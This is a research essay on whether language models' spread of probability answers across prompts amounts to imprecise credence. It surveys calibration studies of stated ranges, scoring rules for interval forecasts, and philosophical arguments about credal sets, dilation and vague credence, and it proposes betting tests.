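This is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the intervals were so wide that accuracy was likely to fall inside them. The average width across the bins was 40 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. The most confident bins, which contained 58 to 88 per cent of the questions, are a harder test because their intervals were only two to four points wide. Accuracy fell below the interval in four of those six bins, though only by a point or two.

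Yang and colleagues take the minimum and maximum of probabilities stated by several models, or by one model in five runs of the same prompt. They treat the five runs as "distinct beliefs", but the runs differ only in the random draw, so sampling error alone would produce an interval. They mainly tested whether wide intervals predict wrong answers. For GPT-5 on a set of difficult exam questions, AUROC was 0.880 with this method and 0.859 with ordinary stated confidence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of open-ended questions, the figures were 0.598 and 0.669, respectively. AUROC does not measure whether the intervals contained the right probabilities.

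An artificial task gives better evidence that the width can track missing knowledge. GPT-5 mini had to work out from examples how a rule transformed strings of letters, while random lower-casing made several spellings of each answer acceptable. The width fell as the number of examples rose, but hardly changed as lower-casing became more frequent. An imprecise credence should behave this way, but a single credence would produce the same pattern if more examples made the model's reports less noisy.

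In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) use the term "credal set" for something quite different. They took 500 story prompts with ten human continuations each, and had four models write ten continuations of every prompt under each of five sampling settings, for a total of 100,000 stories. For each group of ten, they calculated how much the stories differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. These three scores make one point on a graph, and the hull of the 500 points, one per prompt, is their credal set.

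The points are diversity scores, not probability distributions, and the prompts are different stories, not rewordings of one question. The hull therefore gives no lower or upper probability for any claim. Garces Arias and colleagues compared it with human writing rather than with correct answers. The best configuration had a calibration score of 0.434 out of 1. They define this score as the overlap between the human and model hulls, but the overlap they report separately never exceeds 0.033, so it is unclear what the calibration score measures.

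Xin and colleagues come closer to the procedure described here because they vary the wording of a question. Their worst-case rule takes the lowest probability from any paraphrase, so it in effect uses a lower probability without an upper one, although the probabilities come from their trained network. In a test on reworded questions from seven datasets, with a target of 90 per cent, the answer sets chosen by this rule contained the right answer 93.0 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for a plain average. The worst-case sets were generally 5 to 15 per cent larger.

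Conformal prediction can also correct for the range growing as paraphrases are added. If extra paraphrases lower the minimum for every answer, they also lower it for the questions with known answers, and the threshold adjusts, as long as every question gets the same number of paraphrases. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) cites research that uses conformal prediction to construct whole credal sets with a validity guarantee, and Manchingal and colleagues name a similar guarantee for their intervals as future work. Like the coverage guarantee discussed earlier, these guarantees concern correct answers, not the model's state of belief.

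## Can a model state a range for its own confidence?

A researcher can ask the model to state an interval instead of building one from its replies to many prompts. How the researcher could check that interval depends on whether it is a range for a quantity or for a probability. If the model says "The distance is between 200 and 400 kilometres", the researcher can measure the distance on a map and see whether it lies in the range. But seeing whether it rains tomorrow won't show whether the model was right to say "The probability of rain tomorrow is between 0.5 and 0.8".

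Pooling many events helps only a little in checking a model's ranges. If a model states a range of 0.5 to 0.8 for each of 100 events and 65 of them happen, the result fits that range, but it would also fit a range of 0 to 1. Researchers can check a range directly only where they know the real chances, as they do for dice and, approximately, for human lifespans.

### Ranges for quantities

A 90 per cent range should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The share of ranges that contain the true value is called *coverage*. Enormous ranges would get perfect coverage, so researchers also use the *Winkler score*, a penalty equal to the width of the range plus, if the true value falls outside it, the size of the miss multiplied by 2/α, where α is the permitted share of misses (0.1 for a 90 per cent range). If the range is 200 to 400 kilometres and the true distance is 450, the penalty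 is 200 + 20 × 50 = 1,200. With a range of 150 to 500, the penalty would be only 350.

Lowering the bottom of a 90 per cent range by one kilometre adds 1 to the Winkler score for the extra width, but cuts the penalty by 20 if the truth lies below the range. This improves the expected score as long as the forecaster thinks the chance of that is above 1 in 20. The same applies to raising the top. The best range therefore runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of what the forecaster believes, which makes the Winkler score a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that an honest report gets the best expected score.

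Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models to give ranges, in powers of ten, for estimation puzzles such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Across several small models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, ranges that should have contained the answer 99 per cent of the time contained it about 65 per cent of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly raised coverage. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63 per cent of the time when it was asked for 90 per cent confidence, 59 per cent when asked for 95, and 64 per cent when asked for 99.

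More capable models do better, but their ranges are still too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models 1,000 questions about figures that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and let them search a news archive. Coverage of the 90 per cent ranges went from 61.5 per cent for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 75.3. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors from the same company, so models released since may come closer to 90 per cent. The three models tested at several confidence levels gave wider ranges when the prompt asked for more certainty, but not wide enough. All 11 models also tended to give wider ranges where their estimates were further off, so the widths contain some information about what the models don't know.

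Stated ranges also depend on the wording of the request. When the prompt left out the 90 per cent figure, coverage fell from 75 to 68 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 74 to 67 for Claude Opus 4.6, and their log-scale Winkler scores got worse by more than half. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65 to 73 per cent but left GPT-5.1's at around 77.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked six frontier models for probability distributions over real-world quantities. The distributions were about as informative as five observations from the actual data, and the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that changing the amount of reasoning made little difference.

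### Why the ranges are too narrow

People are also overconfident when they give ranges. In experiments with general-knowledge questions, their 90 per cent ranges have often contained the truth only about half the time. The best models in QuantSightBench did better, but they answered different questions and had a search tool, so the comparison is loose. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compared people and models more closely, though on single confidence figures rather than ranges. The two were similarly overconfident when they claimed to be certain, but people's bias shrank as they became less sure, and the models were much more overconfident overall.

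Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, reversed the task by fixing the width of the range and asking for its probability. Models estimated a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, then gave the probability that the estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compared these answers with the real probabilities from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the 11 models' average confidence was 34.2 per cent, while the real probability was 9.6 per cent. Over all the margins, though, the five reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5 per cent, close to the real average of 54.2 per cent. Asking the same models for 90 per cent ranges for the age at death would show whether they go wrong only when they have to produce the range themselves.

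Michael and colleagues favour the simple explanation that much human overconfidence on hard questions arises because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Noise can also make ranges contain the true value less often than they should. Suppose a model's uncertainty about a quantity is normally distributed and its 90 per cent ranges have the right width, but the centre of each range is off by a random error with the same standard deviation as the uncertainty. Those ranges then contain the true value only 76 per cent of the time. If prompts and sampling cause that error, each range is too narrow because it omits the variation between replies.

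Epstein and colleagues propose a related account, in which a model considers only a random slice of the possibilities it has inferred each time it is queried, and gives a range for that slice as if it were the whole. If the slice holds 65 per cent of the probability, a 90 per cent range covers about 59 per cent (0.9 × 65) and a 99 per cent range covers about 64 per cent, which is close to what GPT-4o mini did. Repeated queries should then produce different ranges. Epstein and colleagues prove that, if this account is right, the full 90 per cent range can be recovered by collecting many stated ranges and taking the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. They report no test of this.

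At the 90 per cent level, GPT-4o mini's stated ranges covered 63 per cent of the correct answers, while ranges built from the probabilities of the first token of its answer covered 85 per cent. So the model's output probabilities were spread more widely than its stated ranges implied. The token-based ranges had a worse Winkler score than the stated ones at the 90 per cent level, but a better score at 95 and 99 per cent.

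### Asking for a lower and an upper probability

Besides deriving intervals from repeated runs, Yang and colleagues ask models for probability ranges directly. Their prompt requests two numbers for each candidate answer, the smallest "plausible" probability and the largest "defensible" one. A program checks that the lower probabilities add up to no more than 1, and repeats the request until they do. The upper probabilities should add up to at least 1, but Yang and colleagues don't enforce this because their score for a whole question uses only the lower ones.

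Ranges can pass both checks and still be incoherent. Suppose the probabilities for three rivers are 0.4 to 0.9, 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.3. These ranges pass, but the last two rivers have a combined probability of at least 0.3, so the first can't have more than 0.7, and its upper limit of 0.9 is too high.

For a single answer, the measure of imprecision is the upper probability minus the lower. For a whole question, Yang and colleagues use *maximum mean imprecision*, the widest gap between the upper and lower probability of any set of answers. Ten answers form 1,024 sets, so they use a bound that is easier to calculate. For any set A,

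upper(A) ≤ 1 − (sum of the lower probabilities outside A)

lower(A) ≥ (sum of the lower probabilities inside A)

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap is at most 1 minus the sum of all the lower probabilities. For the three rivers this is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, the probability the model has not assigned to any particular river.

The bound can be far from the exact value. Suppose a credal set consists of the distributions (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) and their averages. Every answer has a lower probability of 0, so the bound is 1, but the widest gap is 0.5. The bound also grows with the number of answers. A model that sets each lower probability 0.05 below its best estimate would have a bound of 0.2 on a question with four answers and 0.5 on one with ten.

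Yang and colleagues also tried *possibility* scores, which rate how plausible each answer is from 0 to 1 and need not add up to 1. The prompt includes an option for answers not on the list. They measure uncertainty by dividing the second-largest score by the largest. If a model gives Canberra 0.8, Sydney 0.2 and any other city 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. This suits open-ended questions, because adding an answer to the list doesn't require lowering the other scores.

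### Ambiguity and ignorance

A probability of 0.5 can describe a fair coin or a question the model has no information about. A range could distinguish the two cases, with 0.5 to 0.5 for the coin and perhaps 0.1 to 0.9 for the question. Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on the letter-string task described earlier, in which lower-casing adds ambiguity and examples reduce ignorance of the rule.

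With 80 examples, ordinary stated uncertainty rose roughly in line with the share of lower-case letters, while the width of the stated ranges stayed nearly flat. With that share fixed at a quarter, going from no examples to 80 reduced the model's errors and narrowed the ranges, but ordinary uncertainty stayed high. Yang and colleagues treat this last result as a failure of single probabilities, but it may not be one. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would give the most likely spelling of a four-letter answer a probability of only 0.75⁴, or 0.32, so its uncertainty about any exact spelling should stay high. Still, unlike a single number, the ranges separated what the model could learn from what it couldn't.

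### Do stated ranges predict mistakes?

Yang and colleagues then tested whether wide ranges tend to accompany wrong answers. They used 200 questions each from MMLU-Pro, which consists of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, and the unambiguous parts of MAQA and AmbigQA, which are open-ended. The table gives AUROC, averaged over five repetitions. "Four answers" means that the model lists its four best answers with probabilities, and only the top answer's probability counts.

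| Method | GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, MAQA | GPT-5, AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probability | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
| Four answers | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| Stated range | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Lowest and highest of five runs | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |
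| Possibility | 0.874 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.678 |

For GPT-5, the stated range is no better than a plain probability. The differences of 0.003, 0.013 and −0.005 are all smaller than the plain probability's standard deviation between repetitions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gains of 0.04 to 0.05 are about twice that standard deviation, so they are probably real. Some of the improvement may come from considering alternatives rather than from giving a range, since listing four answers alone produces more than half of the gain on MMLU-Pro, but almost none on AmbigQA.

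Even a real gain wouldn't show that the model has an imprecise credence. The score in the table is the width of the range for the chosen answer, and width depends partly on position, because a range near 1 can't be very wide. Suppose a model has a single credence p in its answer and always states a range of width p(1 − p) around it. The width is 0.05 when p is 0.95, and 0.21 when p is 0.7. Above 0.5, a narrower range always means a higher p, so width would have the same AUROC as a plain probability. This is roughly what happened with GPT-5. The letter strings are better evidence, because there the width stayed flat while ordinary uncertainty rose. For ordinary questions, researchers could compare answers whose ranges have the same midpoint and check whether those with wider ranges are wrong more often.

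Yang and colleagues also compared the ranges with the answers that the models chose. On AmbigQA, the model's choice matched the answer with the highest lower probability more often than it matched the answer with the highest upper probability or the one with the highest average probability over several clarified versions of the question. A cautious believer with a credal set would choose the answer with the highest lower probability. But that answer will usually have the highest midpoint too, so a model with a single credence would make most of the same choices.

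Yang and colleagues acknowledge that all this assumes the stated figures are approximately rational, which they say nobody can fully verify. There is some reason to doubt it, since in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, models' average confidence in four mutually exclusive options added up to between 198 and 315 per cent, depending on the method, when each option appeared as the model's own answer. The check on the lower probabilities prevents such totals only by rejecting them. A model that had learned how people write about uncertainty could also widen its ranges for obscure questions without having a credal set.

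### Why no fixed score rewards an honest probability range

Developers can train a model to give accurate single probabilities by rewarding it with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no fixed scoring rule rewards honesty for every forecaster if some have imprecise credences.

An example shows why. Ann has a single credence of 0.6 in rain, and Ben has an imprecise credence that runs from 0.5 to 0.7. A rule that gives both of them a reason to be honest must satisfy two conditions:

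- Judged by a probability of 0.6, the report "0.6" has a better expected score than "0.5 to 0.7". Otherwise Ann could do just as well by reporting Ben's range.
- Judged by *every* probability from 0.5 to 0.7, the report "0.5 to 0.7" has an expected score at least as good as "0.6". Otherwise Ben has no clear reason to prefer his honest report.

Since 0.6 lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the conditions contradict each other. Singh and colleagues show that the only rules that never penalise honesty are those that give every report the same score. In practice, a rule that penalises wide ranges encourages Ben to report a single number, and one that rewards caution encourages Ann to report a range. This problem doesn't arise with ranges for quantities, because the Winkler score is applied to two percentiles of a single distribution.

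Their solution involves the person who will use the forecast. This person first announces how likely they are to use each of several ways of turning a range into one probability, then picks one at random after hearing the report. For example, they might choose a random point between the two ends, act on that probability and pay Ben according to the result. Ben doesn't know which point they will pick, so he does best by getting both ends right.

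The incentive can be weak. Suppose the payment depends on squared error and every point is equally likely. If Ben reports 0.6 instead of his true range, his expected squared error rises by only 0.003 on average. The method also requires Ben to judge his prospects as if whichever point comes up were his own credence. Someone whose credence is indeterminate might refuse. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work, so it is unknown whether a language model trained this way would learn to give useful ranges.

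### Comparing stated ranges with the spread across prompts

If a model gives a range of 0.5 to 0.8 for the probability of a claim, we can test that range by rewording the question, asking for a single probability, and checking whether the replies fall within it. No one seems to have published this test. Yang and colleagues compare stated ranges only with correctness.

Some evidence suggests that a model's internal state contains the information needed to state a range. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trained a probe to predict, from a model's internal activations, how widely its numerical answers would vary over repeated samples. The probe's 90 per cent ranges contained between 90 and 91 per cent of the samples. This result applies to repeated samples, not to rewordings, and the model may be unable to report the spread that the probe predicts.

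To run the missing test, researchers could ask for a plain probability of each of several hundred claims in 20 wordings, averaging repeated replies to each wording to reduce sampling error. In separate conversations, they would ask for a lower and upper probability, also in many wordings. They could then measure how often the plain probabilities fall inside the stated ranges, and whether claims with wider ranges also have plain probabilities that vary more across wordings. Both the ranges and this variation shrink near 0 and 1, so they should compare claims with similar average probabilities. Otherwise, the two could match for that reason alone.

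The stated ranges also need to be stable across wordings. A range of 50 to 80 per cent would contain two of the three replies about the Rio Grande (55, 70 and 95 per cent). If another wording produced a range of 85 to 95 per cent, the two ranges wouldn't overlap, and asking for a range would have produced two prompt-dependent numbers instead of one. Stable ranges that contained most of the replies would fit the imprecise reading better, though a model with a single credence could also state such ranges if it had learned how much its replies vary.

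A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because a model's stated range of 0.5 to 0.8 might correctly describe what the evidence supports while its replies vary for unrelated reasons, such as the format of the answer. It would help to add a prompt asking for the range that will contain 90 per cent of the model's replies to rewordings of the question. Researchers can observe these replies, so they could evaluate the range using its coverage and Winkler score.

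## Is a spread of answers across prompts an imprecise belief?

A researcher can always form a range from the lowest and highest of a model's replies, and a model asked for a range will usually give one. Neither range shows that the model's state of belief is a set of probabilities. Philosophers who defend imprecise credences mean more than a number that varies, and they argue from what evidence can support, not from how consistently someone reports a number.

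### Why evidence might not support a single number

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against imprecise credences but begins with a good example in their favour. A stranger on the street pulls three objects from a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. We have no statistics about such bags and no symmetry to reason from, so it seems hard to justify a probability of 18, 54 or 91 per cent that the next object will be toothpaste. A range such as 10 to 80 per cent seems to fit the evidence better. By contrast, if a biased coin has landed heads in 83 per cent of several thousand tosses, our credence in heads on the next toss should clearly be very close to 0.83.

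A faster brain or computer wouldn't help with the bag, because the problem is a lack of evidence. Elga quotes James Joyce, who holds that someone with incomplete or ambiguous evidence should keep every credence function that the evidence doesn't exclude, and Peter Walley, who regards lack of information as the most important source of imprecision. Mark Kaplan thinks a precise credence can even be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his complaint that demanding one sets the wrong ideal, because meeting the demand means "not giving evidence its due".

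A range can also distinguish ignorance from known even chances. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and nobody has tossed a second coin, which may be biased either way. A single credence in heads would be 0.5 for both, but a credal set could run from 0 to 1 for the second.

Defenders of single credences reply that the two credences respond differently to new evidence. If every bias seems equally likely at the start, one head raises the credence for the untested coin from 50 to 67 per cent. For the tested coin, one more head raises it only to 50.5.

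This reply doesn't explain a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the reverse, because yellow wins in both bets. No single credence fits both preferences, but an imprecise one can if the person prefers bets with known chances.

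The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Katie Steele with observing that these choices separate Levi's two kinds of credence, because someone with a single, unmeasured credence would still choose in line with some number in the range. The entry also mentions a rival explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn, and notes that some experiments have found the pattern less common than its fame suggests.

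### Refusing a certain gain

Elga's objection also concerns bets. Sally cares only about money, and her credence in rain tomorrow runs from 10 to 80 per cent. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Sally knows that she will be offered A and then B, and that her opinion about rain won't change in between. If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever the weather.

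For someone with a single credence p, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and bet B has one of 25p − 10. The first is positive when p is below 0.6 and the second when p is above 0.4, so this person always has reason to accept at least one. For Sally, each bet has a positive expected value at one end of her range and a negative one at the other, so it seems permissible for her to refuse each. But if she refuses both, she turns down a guaranteed $5. Levi's two bets, which appeared earlier in this debate, together guarantee $10. According to Elga, Levi accepts that a rational person may refuse both.

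Elga finds this absurd and looks for a rule that would stop Sally. She could bet as if her credence were 45 per cent, the midpoint of her range, and so pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. But if her evidence is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45 per cent, it is surely too thin to justify a maximum price of exactly $45.

Alternatively, refusing A could narrow her range to 60–80 per cent, which would make B attractive. But refusing A gives her no evidence to justify narrowing the range, just as putting on a raincoat gives people no evidence that it will rain. Nor would a plan to accept B if she refuses A bind her, because B has the same consequences for her whether or not she has refused A, and she cares only about consequences. Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires a single credence rather than a range.

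Other philosophers, including Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out a flaw in this argument. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the argument fails against the maximin rule, under which Sally judges each option by its lowest expected value over her range. If she refuses A, she will then refuse B, whose lowest expected value is −$7.50, and end up with nothing. If she accepts A, she will then accept B, because holding both guarantees $5 while holding A alone could have an expected value of −$5. She foresees both outcomes, so she accepts A and then B.

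Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that the objection rests on overly strong assumptions about sequences of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an awkward decision rule wouldn't make imprecise credence a faulty account of belief. People who can't compare two careers may also make a series of choices they would have done better to avoid, but we don't conclude that they secretly rank the careers.

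A language model can have imprecise credences even if Elga is right that a perfectly rational being would not. A model that refused bet A in one conversation and bet B in another also wouldn't violate his premise, which applies only to a bettor who knows about both bets in advance.

### Evidence that widens a range or leaves it alone

Another objection comes from a puzzle by Roger White. Suppose we know nothing about a claim X. Someone who does know takes a fair coin and writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, then covers the original markings and tosses it. Our credence in heads is 0.5. The coin lands with "X" showing. If our credence in X were x, our credence in heads should now be

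0.5x / [0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)] = x

because heads is showing only if X is true. But our credence in X ranges from 0 to 1, so our credence in heads now does too. Seeing "not X" would have had the same effect. Philosophers call this widening *dilation*.

White objects that we know in advance that our credence in heads will become imprecise whatever we see. Under the Reflection principle, our credence now should match the credence we expect to have later, so it should have been imprecise from the start. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that combining Joyce's account with Reflection can lead to inconsistent beliefs. Defenders of Joyce's account would have to reject Reflection or admit that the credence in heads stays precise.

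The best reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to consider each member of the set separately. A member that assigns X a probability of 0.9 assigns heads 0.9 after seeing "X" and 0.1 after seeing "not X", and these average to 0.5. Every member therefore satisfies Reflection. The problem appears only when we summarise the set by its lowest and highest values, which are the same whether we see "X" or "not X".

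That removes the inconsistency, but dilation still causes a practical problem. Suppose a bet wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails, so its expected value is $1 before anyone sees the coin. Someone who follows the maximin rule would decline the bet after looking, whatever the coin showed, and so would pay up to $1 not to look. Elga mentions this willingness to pay to avoid information as a drawback of the rule.

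A range can also be too wide for evidence to change. Evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if a claim is true than if it is false multiplies the odds of every member of the set by 1,000. A range of 0.01 to 0.99 becomes 0.91 to almost 1. But a range of 0 to 1 stays the same, because however strong the evidence is, some starting points are close enough to 0 to stay near it. Walley accepts this, and says that starting ranges close to the maximum can still lead to reasonable conclusions. But those conclusions then depend heavily on the starting range. If the lower end is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the same evidence raises it only to 0.5. Critics such as Susanna Rinard point out that this brings back the arbitrariness that credal sets were meant to avoid.

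Researchers can use this problem to rule out some credal sets in language models. The Mistral model mentioned earlier assigned a confidence of 1 to equivalent answers about titanium under five wordings and 0 under five others. If those were the ends of a credal set that includes every value in between, evidence of this kind could never narrow it. If a sentence from a textbook made all ten replies agree, either the original range wasn't a credal set or the model didn't revise it by Bayes' rule. A reply of 0 might also be a small probability, rounded down.

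### Credence as something vague

Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a credence is a number or a set, because credences are usually vague and both are imperfect models of them. If a credence in rain were exactly the set from 0.7 to 0.9, 0.70 would belong to it and 0.69 would not, but the evidence about tomorrow's weather hardly justifies such a sharp cutoff. Similarly, when someone says that an urn of 100 balls contains *about* 30 black ones, no interval for the other colours has exactly the right endpoints. Lyon borrows David Christensen's comparison with a lake, which has no exact northernmost point, although a map that gives it a range of latitudes is much better than one that gives it a single latitude.

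The essay *Should you go with your best guess?*, which defends indeterminate beliefs, accepts that their boundaries are vague but argues that a set with somewhat arbitrary ends is still less arbitrary than a single number.

Lyon also describes a *fuzzy credal set*, to which each probability belongs to some degree. He draws his own credence in rain as a curve that peaks at 0.8 and falls gradually on both sides. It would be a mistake to read a histogram of a model's replies to many prompts as such a curve, even if it has the same shape. Lyon insists that degrees of membership are not probabilities of any kind, and a single credence with random errors would produce the same histogram.

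On this view, a best guess gives the location of a credence and a range gives its spread. Lyon tested whether both are useful by asking 350 people for a best guess and a lower and upper probability for each of 30 future events. He then averaged their best guesses, weighting each by 1 minus the width of its range. If one person says 80 per cent with a range of 75 to 85, and another says 50 with a range of 20 to 90, the weights are 0.9 and 0.3. The weighted average is 72.5 per cent, compared with 65 for a plain average.

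Weighting improved the Brier score, a measure of squared error, by an average of 7.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 4.2 to 11.1). Using the midpoints of the ranges instead of the best guesses improved it by only 4.8 per cent, so the best guesses contained information that the ranges did not. The experiment doesn't show that the participants' credences were vague, since people with single credences could also have some idea of how reliable those credences are. But it is a good reason to ask models for both a best guess and a range.

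### From a credal set to a family of prompts

Someone with an imprecise credence has all the members of the credal set at once, and the evidence rules none of them out. A model given a family of prompts produces one number for each prompt, and some of those numbers may be mistakes. If it confidently bets at 55 per cent in one conversation and at 95 per cent in another, it has not suspended judgement in either. *Should you go with your best guess?* distinguishes indeterminacy from having a credence that would change on reflection.

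Kaplan offers the most promising link between a spread of answers and an imprecise belief. He observes that if someone insists on a number and we say 0.8, this hardly shows that we have a reason to choose 0.8. A prompt that asks for a probability puts a model in the same position. If its credence ran from 0.5 to 0.95, it would have to pick a number, and a small difference in wording might change which one it picked. Its replies would then scatter over the credal set and indirectly reveal it. However, a misleading prompt could also push a reply outside the set, and we couldn't tell from the replies alone which ones were errors.

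Elga leaves open the possibility that the evidence might permit several *precise* credences. Each conversation could then settle on one of them, and if each conversation is a separate believer, as Beckmann and Butlin propose, the spread is a disagreement among precise believers. Such a model would keep to one number within a conversation, whereas an imprecise believer would remain undecided there too. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's outputs predict one another better when they follow the same piece of reasoning, which fits the account of several precise believers.

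Claims with precise evidence provide a useful check. If a prompt states that a coin has landed heads in 83 per cent of thousands of tosses, nobody in this debate thinks the evidence supports a wide range of credences, so any spread in the replies about that coin is error. If the replies about the stranger's bag varied no more than those about the coin, error could account for all of their variation.

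### Believing what all the prompts agree on

Bas van Fraassen, whom Lyon quotes, says that the members of the set capture a person's vague degrees of belief through what they "have in common". This suggests a way to interpret models without requiring them to have every number at once. *Supervaluationism* is a theory of vague language on which a sentence is definitely true if it is true on every admissible way of making its words precise. A man who is two metres tall is definitely tall, because every sensible cut-off for "tall" is lower. By analogy, a model would definitely believe whatever its answers to all admissible prompts have in common. Replies of 55, 70 and 95 per cent would mean that it definitely considers the Rio Grande more likely than not to be the longer river, but has no definite view on whether the probability is above 60 per cent.

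It is hard to decide which prompts are admissible. Ordinary speakers limit the cut-offs for "tall", since nobody would put one at two and a half metres, but no comparable practice settles which prompts reveal what a model believes. If the researcher decides, they can remove the model's definite belief about the rivers by adding one paraphrase that gets a reply of 45 per cent. If they also admit a prompt that tells the model to play Aristotle, the model may no longer definitely believe that the Earth orbits the Sun.

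Excluding every reply that the evidence doesn't support avoids this problem. But the remaining replies would describe what the model *ought* to believe, so even a badly biased model would get credit for sensible opinions. Researchers could instead rely on the model's own judgments by asking it which questions mean the same thing. This seems fairest to the model, but its answers may also depend on how they ask. As Lyon notes, supervaluationism about language has a similar weakness, because it is also vague which cut-offs are admissible.

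The proposal can still be useful despite these difficulties. Researchers could fix a rule for which prompts count as equivalent before seeing any replies, then report which agreements still hold under a looser rule. Comparisons between claims should hold up better than absolute confidence levels, because a pure prompt bias doesn't change which of two claims the model rates as more likely.

Answers that agree across prompts can also share a mistake. Suppose that under every prompt the model gives at least 55 per cent to a claim and at least 55 per cent to its denial. On the supervaluationist proposal, the model would definitely consider each more likely than not. No probability function can give both a claim and its denial more than 50 per cent, so these answers can't be members of a credal set. The negation test therefore has to come before any appeal to agreement.

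### Prices at which a model neither buys nor sells

A model with an imprecise credence should make different choices from one with a precise but noisy credence. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a claim is true. One model's credence averages 0.7, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Another model has an imprecise credence from 0.5 to 0.8 and trades only if the trade has a positive expected value at every probability in that range. Each model gets offers to buy the ticket and to sell it, in separate conversations.

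| Price of the ticket | Noisy precise model buys | Noisy precise model sells | Imprecise model buys | Imprecise model sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 60 cents | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 70 cents | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 75 cents | 31% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 cents | 2% | 98% | 0% | 100% |

The noisy model's choices change gradually with the price, and its rates of buying and selling add up to 100 per cent at every price. The imprecise model refuses both to buy and to sell between 50 and 80 cents. If its choices were also noisy, it would sometimes buy or sell near the ends of that range, but it would still refuse both in the middle. A single pair of refusals is weak evidence of imprecision, because at 70 cents the noisy model would also refuse both offers a quarter of the time.

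Caution can create a similar band without any imprecision. If a lost cent counts 1.5 times as much as a gained one, someone with a single credence of 0.7 will buy below 61 cents and sell above 78. This is a serious possibility because models have shown risk aversion in earlier tests. A tendency to answer "no" would have the same effect. Offering the same trades on a fair coin provides a control. With the same weighting of losses, a cautious model would refuse to trade on the coin between 40 and 60 cents. Only the extra width of the bands for other claims, compared with the coin's, could count as imprecision.

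A version of Ellsberg's test avoids losses. The model first chooses between a free ticket on the claim and one with a known 65 per cent chance of winning. In another conversation, it chooses between a free ticket *against* the claim and one with a known 35 per cent chance. If the model has a precise credence and prefers the known chance in the first case, its credence is below 0.65, so it should prefer the ticket against the claim in the second. Even if such a model made random errors, its rates of choosing the known chance in the two cases would still add up to 100 per cent. A much higher total would suggest imprecision and a preference for known chances. The claims should be unfamiliar, because a model may have read about Ellsberg's urn and learned how people respond to it.

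Smolin and Wilder offered no bets against an event, so their results can't rule out a range of odds at which a model would refuse to bet either way. Yamin and colleagues let models defer a diagnosis. Deferring looks more like suspending judgement, but a doctor with a precise credence of 0.5 would also defer if a wrong diagnosis were harmful enough.

### Small improvements

Kaplan distinguishes between being indifferent, which means judging two options equally good, and being undecided, which means making no such judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can tell them apart by slightly improving one option, which settles the choice if we are indifferent but may not if we are undecided.

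*Should you go with your best guess?* applies the idea to evidence. Someone who has no idea whether pausing AI development would do more good than harm learns that an open letter supporting a pause has gone from 34,000 to 40,000 signatures. This counts slightly in favour of a pause, but they may reasonably remain undecided.

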